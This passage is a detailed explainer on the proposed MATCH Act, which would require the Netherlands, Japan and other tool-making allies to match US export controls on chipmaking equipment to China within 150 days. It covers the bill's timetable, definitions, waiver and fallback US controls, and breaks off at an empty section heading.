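# The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline for allies to match US controls on chipmaking tools

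## Why does the United States want its allies to restrict chipmaking tools?

The MATCH Act (*Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026) is a bill before the US Congress that would set the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to tighten their limits on trade with China in chipmaking tools. These tools are the machines that make computer chips, along with their parts and software. The United States limits which tools American firms may sell to China and which Chinese plants they may service. The Netherlands and Japan have looser limits, and their firms make tools that China cannot yet replace.

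### The tools and who makes them

Making a single chip takes more than a hundred pieces of equipment. Most of the important ones belong to four groups.

| Kind of tool | What it does | Main makers |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Projects the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating | ASML (Netherlands); Canon and Nikon (Japan), mainly for older chips |
| Etching | Cuts away material where the pattern leaves it exposed | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
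| Deposition | Lays down thin films of new material | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Inspection | Measures the work and finds defects between steps | KLA and Applied Materials (US) |

A wafer, the silicon disc that carries the chips, goes through these steps many times, one layer after another. A plant with excellent etching tools but poor lithography tools still makes poor chips.

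The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a bipartisan panel, spent 11 months gathering data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its October 2025 report, estimates that these five companies hold 80 to 85% of the world market for chipmaking tools, and that ASML alone has about 83% of the market for lithography tools.

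Germany and South Korea also matter. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT is the only supplier of the lenses and mirrors in ASML's machines, and ASML has told investors that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". South Korea is a production hub for chipmaking tools, partly through subsidiaries of American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers. The House bill applies to any country that makes the covered equipment and is not a "country of concern" such as China or Russia, but it doesn't name specific allies. The definition includes components, so Germany could qualify because of Zeiss's optics.

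Advanced AI chips need the best of these tools. The industry grades chips by "node", a figure in nanometres that roughly tracks how small their features are. A processor at the 3 nm node can hold hundreds of billions of transistors. Chipmakers normally print features that fine with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China. The most advanced lithography that China can buy is deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, which shines the light through a layer of water. Chinese plants can use it to make 7 nm chips and perhaps finer ones, but with lower efficiency and more faulty chips.

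AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips joined by vertical wires. Making those wires takes specialised etching and deposition tools, which the House bill lists along with DUV immersion machines.

Restrictions on chipmaking tools have a large effect on Chinese output. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026), an article by a think tank that supports the bill, cites reports that Huawei will make 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR AI chips in 2026. The think tank estimates that this is less than 1% of the output of US-designed chips, adjusted for quality.

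China is trying to build its own tools. Chinese toolmakers supplied 14% of their home market in 2023, up from 6% in 2020, mostly outside lithography. When the Select Committee reported, a Chinese firm was testing a prototype DUV machine with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, but no Chinese company had a commercially viable one. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, rates Chinese etching and deposition tools at or near the level that advanced chips require, but finds no ready substitute in lithography. The sponsors describe the covered tools as ones that China cannot build for itself, a description that fits lithography better than the other tools.

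### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, keeps a list of items subject to export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and gives each type of tool a code. A licence requirement then specifies the destinations for which a listed item needs government permission. A countrywide control covers every buyer in a country. Other controls cover only certain buyers, and for these BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of companies and institutes that it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy.

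The last part is the licensing policy, which sets how officials decide on applications. They may judge each case on its merits, refuse unless the applicant overcomes a presumption of denial, or refuse outright under a policy of denial.

The licensing policy can matter more than the Entity List itself, because a listed company can keep buying tools if BIS licenses the sales. BIS added SMIC to the list in December 2020, but it set a presumption of denial only for tools "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nm and below. It reviewed applications for all other tools case by case. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC or its restricted affiliates from January 2021 to December 2024. BIS approved 110, denied 22, and either returned the rest without a decision or had yet to rule on them. The committee thought it very likely that the approved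 tools were for older kinds of chips.

BIS also restricts some exports based on what the buyer makes. American firms and citizens need a licence to support any Chinese plant that produces advanced chips, which for processors means 16/14 nm and below. Support includes repairing a machine the plant already owns.

US export controls bind American companies and goods. Dutch law normally governs the sale of a Dutch machine to a buyer in Shanghai. The United States can restrict such a sale through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with US technology. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from the version of the rule that covers most chipmaking tools.

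### Where allied rules are looser

The clearest difference between US and allied controls is in servicing. KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials need a licence from BIS to maintain tools at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. ChinaTalk reported in June 2026 that ASML and Tokyo Electron may still maintain tools at these plants, including tools that their governments would no longer let them sell.

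Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' plants to calibrate tools and change worn parts. China has imported hundreds of Dutch DUV immersion machines, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026), a briefing in favour of the bill, and all of them depend on this maintenance. Some experts think that China's most advanced tools would stop working within a year without it. ChinaTalk doubts that the plants would stop running. Most of the engineers are Chinese, hired locally, and could keep doing the same job for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace, especially the lasers that supply a lithography machine's light, though Chinese and unauthorised suppliers might provide some.

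The rules on DUV immersion machines also have a gap. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted exports to China of ASML's three most capable models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Most Chinese buyers could still get the older NXT:1980i, because the American licence requirement for it applies only to certain advanced plants. Chinese orders for the 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Over the two years to fiscal 2024, China's share of the immersion machines ASML sold rose from 26% to 70%.

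The buyers said the machines were for plants making older chips. The 1980i is useful at 28 nm, but it can also make 7 nm chips at a lower yield. The Select Committee suspected some of the machines were ending up in advanced production, but it did not document a case.

Licensing policies also differ. The United States presumes denial for exports of advanced tools to China, while the Dutch authorities review applications case by case and Japan requires a licence but has no embargo. Identical control lists can therefore produce different results. The Foundation for American Innovation named older DUV tools and maintenance as the most important things that Dutch and Japanese firms could still provide to China in April 2026. BIS has made no substantive update to the US chip and tool controls since December 2024.

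### How much China buys, and from whom

China is the world's largest market for chipmaking tools. It bought $10.99 billion of them in the first quarter of 2026, about 30% of the world total, according to industry figures in TelecomLead's *Global Semiconductor Equipment Market Reaches Record $36.55 bn in Q1 2026*. In the previous quarter, it bought $13.13 billion, or about 36%. World sales rose to $40.53 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade association SEMI (2026), and EconoTimes' *Global Semiconductor Equipment Billings Rise 45% to Record $48.84 Billion* (2026) reports SEMI's total for the third.

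Those figures show where tools go but do not separate American sellers from Dutch or Japanese ones. The best source for that breakdown is still the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose data cover fiscal year 2024. China spent $38 billion with the five big toolmakers that year, 39% of their worldwide revenue. American firms made a large share of these sales because they could sell most tools to most Chinese plants.

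The national difference appears in sales to Chinese companies that were already on a US restricted list at the time of sale:

- The three American firms together sold them $786 million worth of tools.
- Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion worth.
- ASML sold them $2.98 billion worth.

Between 2022 and 2024, the American firms' sales to companies the committee classed as "restricted" fell by 56%, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to them more than tripled. The committee counted a company as restricted if it was on any of three US lists. One of those lists covers only investment, so a sale to a restricted company did not always need a licence. The committee did not allege that anyone had broken the law.

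The two allied firms' sales to these buyers were about $4.2 billion, or 11% of what China spent. That understates the trade with companies that worry the US government, because companies are often added to the lists late. In 2024, Lam Research's sales to companies already on a list fell by $900 million, while its sales to companies added by February 2025 rose by about $2 billion. The committee thought Lam might have shifted sales from the first group to the second. An American firm could do this legally, and stricter Dutch and Japanese rules would not have prevented it; only a countrywide control would have.

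### The sponsors' case

Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and his co-sponsor, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, want the bill to address two problems, which *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) calls "Entity-Based Gaps" and "Allied Asymmetry". Entity-based gaps arise because a listed Chinese company can buy through a front company or a subsidiary that is not listed. Allied asymmetry means that Dutch and Japanese firms supply tools and servicing that American firms must refuse. The senators say that allied companies are "backfilling" American tools, and Ricketts complains that "This status quo puts American companies last."

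The security argument is about AI and the Chinese military. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, put it most strongly in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026): "Without these tools, China can't make their own chips". That overstates the case today, since SMIC was making 7 nm chips for Huawei by 2023 with tools it had already imported. The claim is sounder about future growth in production, because new advanced plants need new machines and existing ones need replacement parts.

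Others stress industry and jobs. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership* reports that John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the Select Committee, wants the next decade of growth in chip manufacturing to be in the United States and allied countries. His committee recommended the bill in April in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026).

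The complaint about lost business is strongest against Tokyo Electron, which competes directly with the American firms in etching, deposition and cleaning. It is weaker against ASML, which made about 70% of the allied sales to restricted buyers in 2024. Because no American company makes lithography machines that could replace ASML's, few of those orders would have gone to an American firm under any rules, and the case for restricting ASML has to rest on security.

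The United States is also partly responsible for the asymmetry. Successive administrations adopted strict rules first and gave the Netherlands and Japan time to follow, and the United States chose to exempt 33 countries. The bill's sponsors reply that the allies have had long enough. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whose endorsement the senators published with their announcement, accuses foreign suppliers of using the delay to "free ride, backfill, or slow-roll their alignment".

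In April the sponsors proposed to cut off servicing at the Chinese plants that concern them most. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that negotiators had softened this by December, so that firms such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted tools in China but would not face an outright ban.

The House bill of 2 April 2026 and its Senate companion, S. 4281 (2026), would give allied governments 150 days to control these tools and their servicing as strictly as the United States does. If a government missed the deadline, US agencies would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment. The bill is not law as of 6 December 2026, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 22 April. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave what Faisal describes as the last approval needed to attach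 it to the annual defence bill.

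## What would happen between enactment and day 150?

The 150-day deadline comes from the House bill that Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced on 2 April 2026. Every deadline in that bill runs from the day it becomes law. US agencies would have to open talks with allied governments at once. By day 150, they would either certify to Congress that every allied supplier country had matched American controls or send it a list of those that had not. Baumgartner's replacement text later that month, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), allows more time.

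### The timetable

Lawmakers who back the chip measures want them in the year-end defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), so New Year is a convenient date for an example. If the House bill became law as introduced on 1 January 2027, the timetable would look like this:

| Day | Date | What would be due |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 January 2027 | Start of talks with allied governments |
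| 60 | 2 March | List of covered equipment and covered facilities |
| 90 | 1 April | Briefing to Congress on the talks |
| 150 | 31 May | New US regulations, and either the certification or the list of countries that have not matched |
| 180 | 30 June | Report to Congress on the controls in force |
| 240 | 29 August | Latest possible deadline, if the agencies grant a waiver |

The lists and reports go to two committees, Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs.

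If the agencies finished the official list on day 60, allied governments would have 90 days to work from it. If the agencies finished late, the 150-day deadline would not move, because both deadlines run from enactment. The agencies would have no duty to publish the list or share it with allies, though the talks could hardly succeed if allies didn't see it. A government that wanted a head start could begin with the tools the bill names, such as DUV immersion machines, which must be on the list whatever the agencies' review finds.

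At the day-90 briefing, the agencies would tell members of the two committees how the talks were going and which countries had yet to adopt which controls. They would also assess what incentives might persuade those countries to adopt them. The bill schedules no other briefing on the talks before the deadline, and a country identified as behind at this stage would face no penalty.

By day 150, US agencies would also have to put all American-made covered equipment under countrywide controls and place every covered facility in a country of concern under "comprehensive U.S. restrictions", which the bill does not define. Allies would therefore be trying to match rules that the United States was still writing, some of them stricter than today's. For instance, BIS has approved many sales of older tools to SMIC case by case, but under the House bill every SMIC plant would be a covered facility.

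BIS could write these rules quickly because the bill carries over an exemption in Title 50 of the U.S. Code that frees export controls from the usual federal rulemaking and court review procedures. BIS would not have to publish a draft and collect comments, and a toolmaker could not challenge the rules in court by the usual route. Before any change to the Export Administration Regulations, the president would still have to notify the same two committees and explain the reasons for it.

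### Who decides

The Secretary of State and the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, would make the decisions. They would act "in coordination with" the Secretaries of Energy and Defense, and any of the four could send a deputy. The bill calls them the "covered agency heads".

The State Department and BIS must certify jointly. If the State Department thought Japan had done enough and BIS disagreed, they could not certify, and the bill has no procedure for settling the dispute. The duty to impose US controls applies unless the agencies certify, so it would arise even if they missed the deadline and sent Congress nothing. However, the new export controls apply only to countries on the agencies' list. If the agencies never drew one up, it isn't clear which countries' exports they would have to restrict.

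It is doubtful that the agencies could run several sets of talks at once. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that BIS has lost many staff, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements of this kind. BIS has also limited travel to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum where governments coordinate export controls, and cut back staff contact with foreign governments. The House bill orders the agencies to prioritize the talks but provides no money or staff for them.

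### What counts as matching

An ally would need both a countrywide control on covered equipment and a control on everything that goes to covered facilities.

Under the countrywide control, an ally would require a licence to export, re-export, transfer or service covered equipment anywhere in a country of concern, and would refuse the applications. The countries of concern are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the Secretary of State may add more from an existing US list. China is the one that matters commercially. An ally has to control only what falls under its own jurisdiction, so the Netherlands would be responsible for Dutch exports but not for what ASML ships from a plant in another country.

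The control on covered facilities applies to fewer places but many more goods. The ally would have to refuse licences to send any "applicable item" to a covered facility, or to service such an item there. An applicable item is anything that BIS regulates or could regulate, including foreign products that have any controlled American content or contain a chip presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. An air compressor with a control chip could qualify. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026) compares these restrictions to the Entity List, which also applies to far more than chipmaking tools.

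Servicing also has a broad meaning. It includes installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and troubleshooting, whether done in person or remotely, as well as sharing good maintenance practice.

ChinaTalk describes the bill as vague about spare parts and asks whether the Japanese firm Gigaphoton could keep delivering replacement lasers for lithography machines that ASML was no longer allowed to service. The House text seems fairly clear that, if the laser is an applicable item, Japan would have to refuse its export to a plant such as SMIC's to match US controls. ChinaTalk also questions how strictly governments would enforce such a rule, which is harder to answer.

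An ally could also qualify with "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect". A government could therefore keep its own laws and procedures if they stopped the same trade. The Dutch practice of judging each application on its merits would not qualify now, because some applications succeed, but it might if the licensing office refused nearly all of them. The bill sets no measure of "practical effect", such as a maximum number of approvals, so the two agency heads would have to decide whether an ally's controls qualify.

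The agencies must certify that all allied supplier countries "have implemented" the controls, so an announcement, a draft regulation or a bill before parliament would not be enough. The Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner describes a softer test, in which the United States acts alone if allies "cannot demonstrate progress" in time. Under the bill, however, progress matters only for the waiver.

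The instructions for the talks refer to exports to covered facilities and servicing at them, but the certification clause mentions neither. It requires only "license requirements for all applicable items, with a licensing policy of denial". Read literally, that would oblige an ally to refuse licences for a vast range of ordinary goods to every destination, which the sponsors cannot have intended. The sensible reading is that the clause refers to the controls sought in the talks. An ally might still argue that it could qualify for certification without stopping all servicing at covered facilities. That would make little difference for its most important machines, because the countrywide control already includes servicing of covered equipment.

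### Which tools are covered

Covered equipment generally means any chipmaking tool or component that neither China nor any other country of concern produces in high volume and with capabilities comparable to the market leader's product. The agencies decide which tools meet that description.

Their discretion has limits, because the bill sets a minimum list:

- any chipmaking equipment, material or software that already needs a US licence for every destination in a country of concern;
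- all DUV immersion machines, all tools for cryogenic etching (etching at very low temperature) and for depositing cobalt, and all deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias, the vertical wires in high-bandwidth memory;
- all chipmaking tools and components under three codes in the US control list, 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, except any item that the agencies decide to leave out.

The machines in the second group count "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". Overlay is how accurately a lithography machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. Older, less accurate models would therefore count too, including ASML's NXT:1980i, which Chinese plants bought in large numbers after the Dutch restricted its successors.

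BIS created code 3B993 in December 2024 for certain tools that it was releasing from the stricter controls of 3B001, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024). The House bill would presumptively put those tools under a policy of denial for all of China, though BIS could argue for exempting individual items. The bill would therefore reverse a choice that BIS had made less than two years before the bill's introduction.

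The general test and the minimum list can also give different results. ChinaTalk considers Chinese etching and deposition tools close to the level that advanced chips require. If Chinese firms could also build them in volume, some would fail the general test, but the types the bill names would stay covered. The comparison with the market leader is also fixed at the date of enactment. The agencies would repeat their review every year, but on the bill's wording, a tool that China learned to mass-produce in 2029 would remain covered.

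### Which plants are covered

A plant can be a covered facility because of what it makes. Any plant in a country of concern that produces "advanced-node" chips qualifies, unless it falls under the exception for foreign owners. The bill borrows its definition of these chips from the Export Administration Regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* sets a threshold for each main type:

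| Type of chip | Advanced if it has |
|---|---|
| Logic, such as processors | A 16/14 nm node or below, or transistors that are not flat |
| NAND, the memory used for storage | 128 layers or more |
| DRAM, the working memory of a computer | A memory cell smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die |

A DRAM chip has to meet only one of its three criteria. The last of them is aimed at high-bandwidth memory.

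A plant can also be covered because of who owns it, regardless of what it makes. The bill names Huawei and Hua Hong, a large contract chipmaker. It identifies three more companies only by citing "section 5949(j)(3)", without naming the law. ChinaTalk traces the section to the defence act for fiscal year 2023. A client alert on that act, *The NDAA Includes Prohibitions Targeting Semiconductors Similar to Section 889*, lists the companies as SMIC and the memory makers ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), with their subsidiaries and affiliates. The ownership list also includes every Chinese toolmaker. Their factories don't make chips, but cutting them off from foreign parts would slow China's effort to replace imported machines.

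For these companies, the distinction between advanced and older chips would no longer matter. A Hua Hong plant making 55 nm chips for household appliances would face the same controls as SMIC's most advanced production line. Selling a plant would not exempt it from the controls, because the definition includes any plant that one of the companies has ever owned or controlled.

The ownership rule also covers plants owned by any firm that has a joint venture, a joint research agreement or a "similar type of arrangement" with a listed company, even if the plant is not in a country of concern. Read literally, the rule would make all of a European chipmaker's plants covered facilities, including those in Europe, if the chipmaker had a research agreement with Huawei. The sponsors probably did not intend this. The same passage also refers to the wrong paragraph of the bill, so it may just need better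 drafting.

### The exception for foreign-owned plants

Some of the advanced plants in China belong to companies from allied countries. The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix both have plants there that depend on imported lithography machines. CSIS reports that both have received one-year waivers that let them import foreign DUV machines.

The House bill would let shipments to these plants continue if the plant existed on the date of enactment and if both the company that owns and operates it and that company's ultimate parent are headquartered outside any country of concern. A plant built later, or one that Samsung sold to a Chinese buyer, would not qualify. The bill does not address new production lines that a foreign owner adds to an old plant, so the agencies would probably have to settle that question early.

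The exception for foreign-owned plants in the definition of countrywide controls covers "exports" but does not mention servicing. ASML might therefore be free to deliver a new machine to SK Hynix but need a licence, subject to a policy of denial, to maintain it. This looks like an oversight. The exception also does not apply to plants that are covered because of ownership or partnerships, so a foreign chipmaker that has a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker could lose its protection.

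### Which countries would have to match

The bill defines an "allied supplier country" as any country that makes covered equipment, except a country of concern. A country can qualify even if it has no treaty with the United States or makes very little of the equipment. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the 150-day limit as a deadline for "the Netherlands, Japan, and other allied chipmaking tool suppliers". The Netherlands is certain to qualify, since every DUV immersion machine counts as covered equipment and ASML makes them there. Japan would almost certainly qualify through its lithography, etching and deposition tools.

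Beyond those two, membership depends on the equipment list due on day 60. Listing Zeiss's optics could add Germany, and listing a tool assembled in South Korea could add that country. A government might learn only on day 60 that it had 90 days to change its laws.

The length of the list also affects the chance of certification, because the agencies can certify only if all allied supplier countries have matched. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan had matched by 31 May 2027, but the agencies had listed German optics and Germany had not acted. The agencies could not certify and would instead send Congress a list naming only Germany. The new US export controls would then apply to covered equipment from Germany but not from the Netherlands or Japan, so a country would have a reason to match even if it expected others to fail. Matching would not protect it completely, however, because a failure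 to certify also triggers a separate US rule on servicing at covered facilities, which is not limited to the countries named to Congress.

An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could keep the equipment list short, particularly for components, to reduce the number of governments it had to satisfy. One that wanted leverage over more countries could lengthen it. Congress would see the list and could object, but the bill gives it no vote on its contents.

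### The waiver

The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days. In the example, a full extension would move it from 31 May to 29 August 2027.

The bill's conditions for the waiver are more demanding than suggested by the Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, which describes it as available "if additional time is required". The Under Secretary and the Secretary of State would need the agreement of the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, who could therefore block an extension. All four would have to certify that the extension served US national security, despite the risk that China would use the delay to stockpile tools. They would also have to certify that at least one allied government was taking "concrete, verifiable steps", as fast as its own laws allowed, towards controls at least as strict as those the United States would otherwise impose.

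A report to Congress would have to explain the reasons for the extension, what the agencies expected to achieve with it, and what they had already done to prevent stockpiling. The stockpiling requirement could be awkward to meet, since the tools most worth stockpiling are Dutch and Japanese, and the extra time is meant to let those governments finish their own rules. The bill gives no example of a suitable step to prevent stockpiling.

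Progress by a single ally would be enough to justify the waiver. If Japan were close to finishing and the Netherlands had not started, the agencies could cite Japan's progress, and the Netherlands would get the same extra 90 days. The extension would also give the United States more time to complete its own regulations, which fall under the same deadline.

A waiver would not delay the report to Congress due on day 180. In it, the agencies must certify that exports of covered equipment to countries of concern, and exports to and servicing at covered facilities, all need an American or allied licence under a policy of denial. The report would be due on 30 June 2027, two months before the allies' new deadline under a full waiver. The agencies could not truthfully make that certification unless the allies had matched the US controls early.

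### Lifting and restoring the controls

A country that missed the deadline could still escape the US controls by matching them later. The agencies would decide this country by country, so Japan would not have to wait for Germany. After notifying the two committees, the agencies could end or ease the controls on items exported from that country. The bill says only that they "may" do so, so a government that changed its laws would have no right to relief.

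If the agencies found that the country had since "materially weakened, suspended, or revoked" its own rules, they would have to tell Congress within 60 days and, by the same deadline, reimpose the controls they had lifted.

This works only for countries that missed the original deadline. If the Netherlands matched in time, the agencies certified that it had, and the Dutch relaxed their rules a year later, the United States would have no earlier controls to restore, and the bill does not provide for a second certification. The bill also sets no new deadline for allies to control tools that the agencies add in later annual reviews. In either case, the pressure would come from the annual version of the day-180 report, in which the agencies would have to repeat their certification about licences. BIS could also act under its existing powers, but the House bill would not require it to.

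Under the House text, the act would expire five years after enactment, which is 1 January 2032 in the example. Obligations and proceedings that began before then would continue, and BIS could keep similar controls under its general authority. But from that date a president could also relax the controls without asking Congress to change the law. ChinaTalk expects the bill to make US chip controls "almost immutable", but the expiry would make them less permanent than that.

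## What would follow if an ally missed the deadline?

If the agencies could not certify that every ally had matched American controls, they would have to extend those controls to equipment from the countries that had not. ASML, for example, would need an American licence for sales to China that only the Dutch government controls today, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would refuse it. BIS would also have to restrict the servicing of machines that Chinese plants already own. Much of the legal framework already exists, because BIS claimed authority over many foreign-made tools in 2024 and then exempted the main allies.

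### How US rules reach foreign-made tools today

A foreign company needs an American licence if its product is "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), meaning the United States claims authority over it, and those regulations require a licence for that product, buyer and destination. Many products that are subject to the EAR need no licence.

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product becomes subject to the EAR when controlled American parts, software or technology make up more than a set share of its value. For most goods going to China, that share is 25%.

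The Foreign Direct Product Rule depends on how companies made the product, so it can apply to a machine with no American parts. The rule has several versions, each for a particular combination of goods, buyers and destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added two for chipmaking tools. Either one can reach a machine through a single chip:

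1. An American company designs an etching tool.
2. A chip plant in Taiwan uses that tool to make an ordinary controller chip.
3. A toolmaker in another country puts the chip into its own machine.
4. The toolmaker sells the machine to a Chinese buyer, and the United States claims authority over the sale.

Modern chipmaking tools need chips to function. BIS found American tools so common in chip plants that it presumes any given chip was made with at least one of them. An exporter whose tool contains a chip must therefore treat the chip as a "red flag", a warning sign to resolve before shipping. The exporter could still try to show that the chip came from a plant with no American tools.

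One of the 2024 versions covers specified advanced tools sent anywhere in China or to other countries under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of tools but applies only to deals involving certain companies on the Entity List. BIS marks these companies with a "footnote 5" because of their actual or potential role in making advanced chips.

The same regulation set the de minimis threshold at zero for tools in either group that contain an American chip. BIS also applies a zero threshold to some DUV immersion machines going to plants that make advanced processors, unless the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023.

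### The exemption for allies

Exports from 33 countries are exempt from most of these licence requirements. The list of exempt countries includes Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to international export control forums and have the legal power to impose their own controls on the tools. The list was still in force in early March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations (*Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*).

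A country outside the list can also avoid the licence requirement for advanced tools by adopting equivalent controls. To qualify, it must put the same items on its control list and apply the same licensing policy as the United States.

The exemption depends largely on where a shipment starts. ASML would need an American licence to send an advanced machine to China from a country that was not on the list and had no equivalent controls. A Dutch or Japanese company also needs a licence to transfer certain tools from another user inside China to a footnote 5 company.

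Servicing needs no exemption because US limits on supporting advanced Chinese plants do not usually apply to a Dutch engineer repairing a Dutch machine.

### What the bill would add

The House bill would go well beyond the 2024 regulation. BIS's presumption about chips applies only to chipmaking tools, while the bill's "applicable items" include any product that contains a chip. The bill's presumption also covers chips *designed* with American technology, including those laid out with American design software. The bill gives exporters no procedure to rebut the presumption.

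The de minimis threshold would fall to zero for any controlled American content, whether or not it is a chip. The Senate bill leaves out the word "controlled", so an American-made bolt that needs no export licence could bring a whole Japanese machine under US authority.

These definitions would not create a licence requirement by themselves. They set out how far the agencies' regulations must reach. After a missed deadline, the House bill would require regulations that:

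- apply countrywide controls to covered equipment and components exported from the countries on the agencies' list;
- require a licence to service any applicable item at a covered facility, with a policy of denial;
- prohibit exports of any applicable item from the listed countries to a covered facility.

Under the export ban, a Japanese firm could still sell an ordinary air-conditioning unit to most Chinese factories, but not to one owned by Hua Hong.

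The servicing rule is not limited to listed countries, so ASML's engineers would need an American licence to work at SMIC even if the Netherlands had matched US controls in time and only Germany had not. The Senate bill would require the licence only for items also under the jurisdiction of an ally that had not matched the controls, so Germany's failure alone would not affect Dutch servicing of Dutch machines.

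The Senate bill also makes it harder to start the process against an ally. The agencies would have to impose controls on the country only if they certified that they had exhausted diplomacy with it and that further delay would materially undermine US national security. Under the House bill, they would have to impose controls by default.

The House bill's equipment controls apply only to goods exported from a listed country, so a Dutch company could avoid them by shipping a tool from a factory in an unlisted country. The 2024 regulation might still cover that shipment, depending on the tool, the buyer and the country. The House committee text narrows this gap by adding re-exports from listed countries and shipments from countries of concern, so it would cover a Dutch machine that a Chinese owner resold to a plant in Russia.

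### Restricting American parts

The House bill also lets the agencies restrict what companies may do with "essential components" that are already under US jurisdiction, so BIS would not have to claim authority over a whole foreign machine. For example, BIS could require a licence to supply an American laser for any lithography machine going to China, and then refuse to grant it. The Dutch toolmaker could still buy the same laser for a machine going to Taiwan.

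This route has a legal advantage because BIS would not need to rely on a presumption about who made the chips inside a Dutch machine. An American-made part is already subject to the EAR when it leaves the United States, and its manufacturer has to obey US law.

BIS already uses a similar control against Chinese toolmakers. Companies need a licence to supply many American parts that they know a Chinese firm will use to develop or produce chipmaking tools. The control also applies when another company first builds the parts into something else. The bill would let BIS use the same method against companies in allied countries.

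A control on essential American parts would work best where a toolmaker had no other supplier, though the bill does not define "essential". A company with a large stock of these parts could keep building machines for a while, unless the regulations also covered parts it had already received. A control on the whole machine would cover machines built from that stock, so the agencies might want to use both methods, as the bill allows.

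### What the House committee text adds

The committee text suggests several ways to write the new controls. The simplest is to remove exemptions for allied countries. If BIS removed the Netherlands from its list of 33 exempt countries, the 2024 regulation would apply to many Dutch tools without a new theory of jurisdiction. The Dutch government could argue that its controls were equivalent, but it would probably lose that argument as long as it judged license applications case by case and the United States presumed they would be denied.

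Deleting a country's name from the list would not be enough to carry out the bill, however. The 2024 regulation covers some older DUV immersion machines only when a footnote 5 company is involved, and it does not require a licence for all servicing. Deleting a name would also make no difference to South Korea, which is not on the list.

The committee text also directs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to consider "clarifying" General Prohibition 10 and section 764.2 of the Export Administration Regulations. General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with an item if they know that an export violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. Section 764.2 lists violations, including "acting with knowledge of a violation". In its 2024 regulation, BIS warned that servicing or upgrading a tool with a doubtful licence history could break this rule.

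That would help against machines that reached China illegally, but it is a weaker basis for stopping work on the many machines that Chinese plants bought lawfully. BIS has suggested one way to reach some of those, by treating a request to service a tool as a red flag if a third party has altered it for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence. For the rest, BIS would probably have to write a new licence requirement, which the committee text also orders. Unlike the original House bill, that text does not require BIS to refuse the servicing licences.

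When the controls took effect, the head of BIS would have to send "is-informed" letters to the chief executives of companies in allied countries and China that make covered equipment and components. These letters tell a company that particular export rules apply to it, and would describe the controls, the company's obligations and the penalties. Some violations depend on what a company knew, and executives who had received a letter would find it hard to claim they didn't know the rules.

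One clause in the committee text could undermine the rest. Under it, nothing in the act directs the "covered agency heads" to enact unilateral controls where an ally's controls lack the same practical effect. The clause is probably meant to keep American companies from facing stricter rules than their foreign competitors. But the controls of an ally that misses the deadline will, by definition, lack that effect, so an administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could cite the clause as a reason not to act.

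The definitions offer an answer to that argument. The duty to extend the controls falls on the Secretary of Commerce, whereas the "covered agency heads" are the head of BIS and the Secretary of State. Read literally, the clause does not limit the Commerce secretary's duty. Congress would be safer rewriting the clause than relying on that distinction.

### When the controls would take effect

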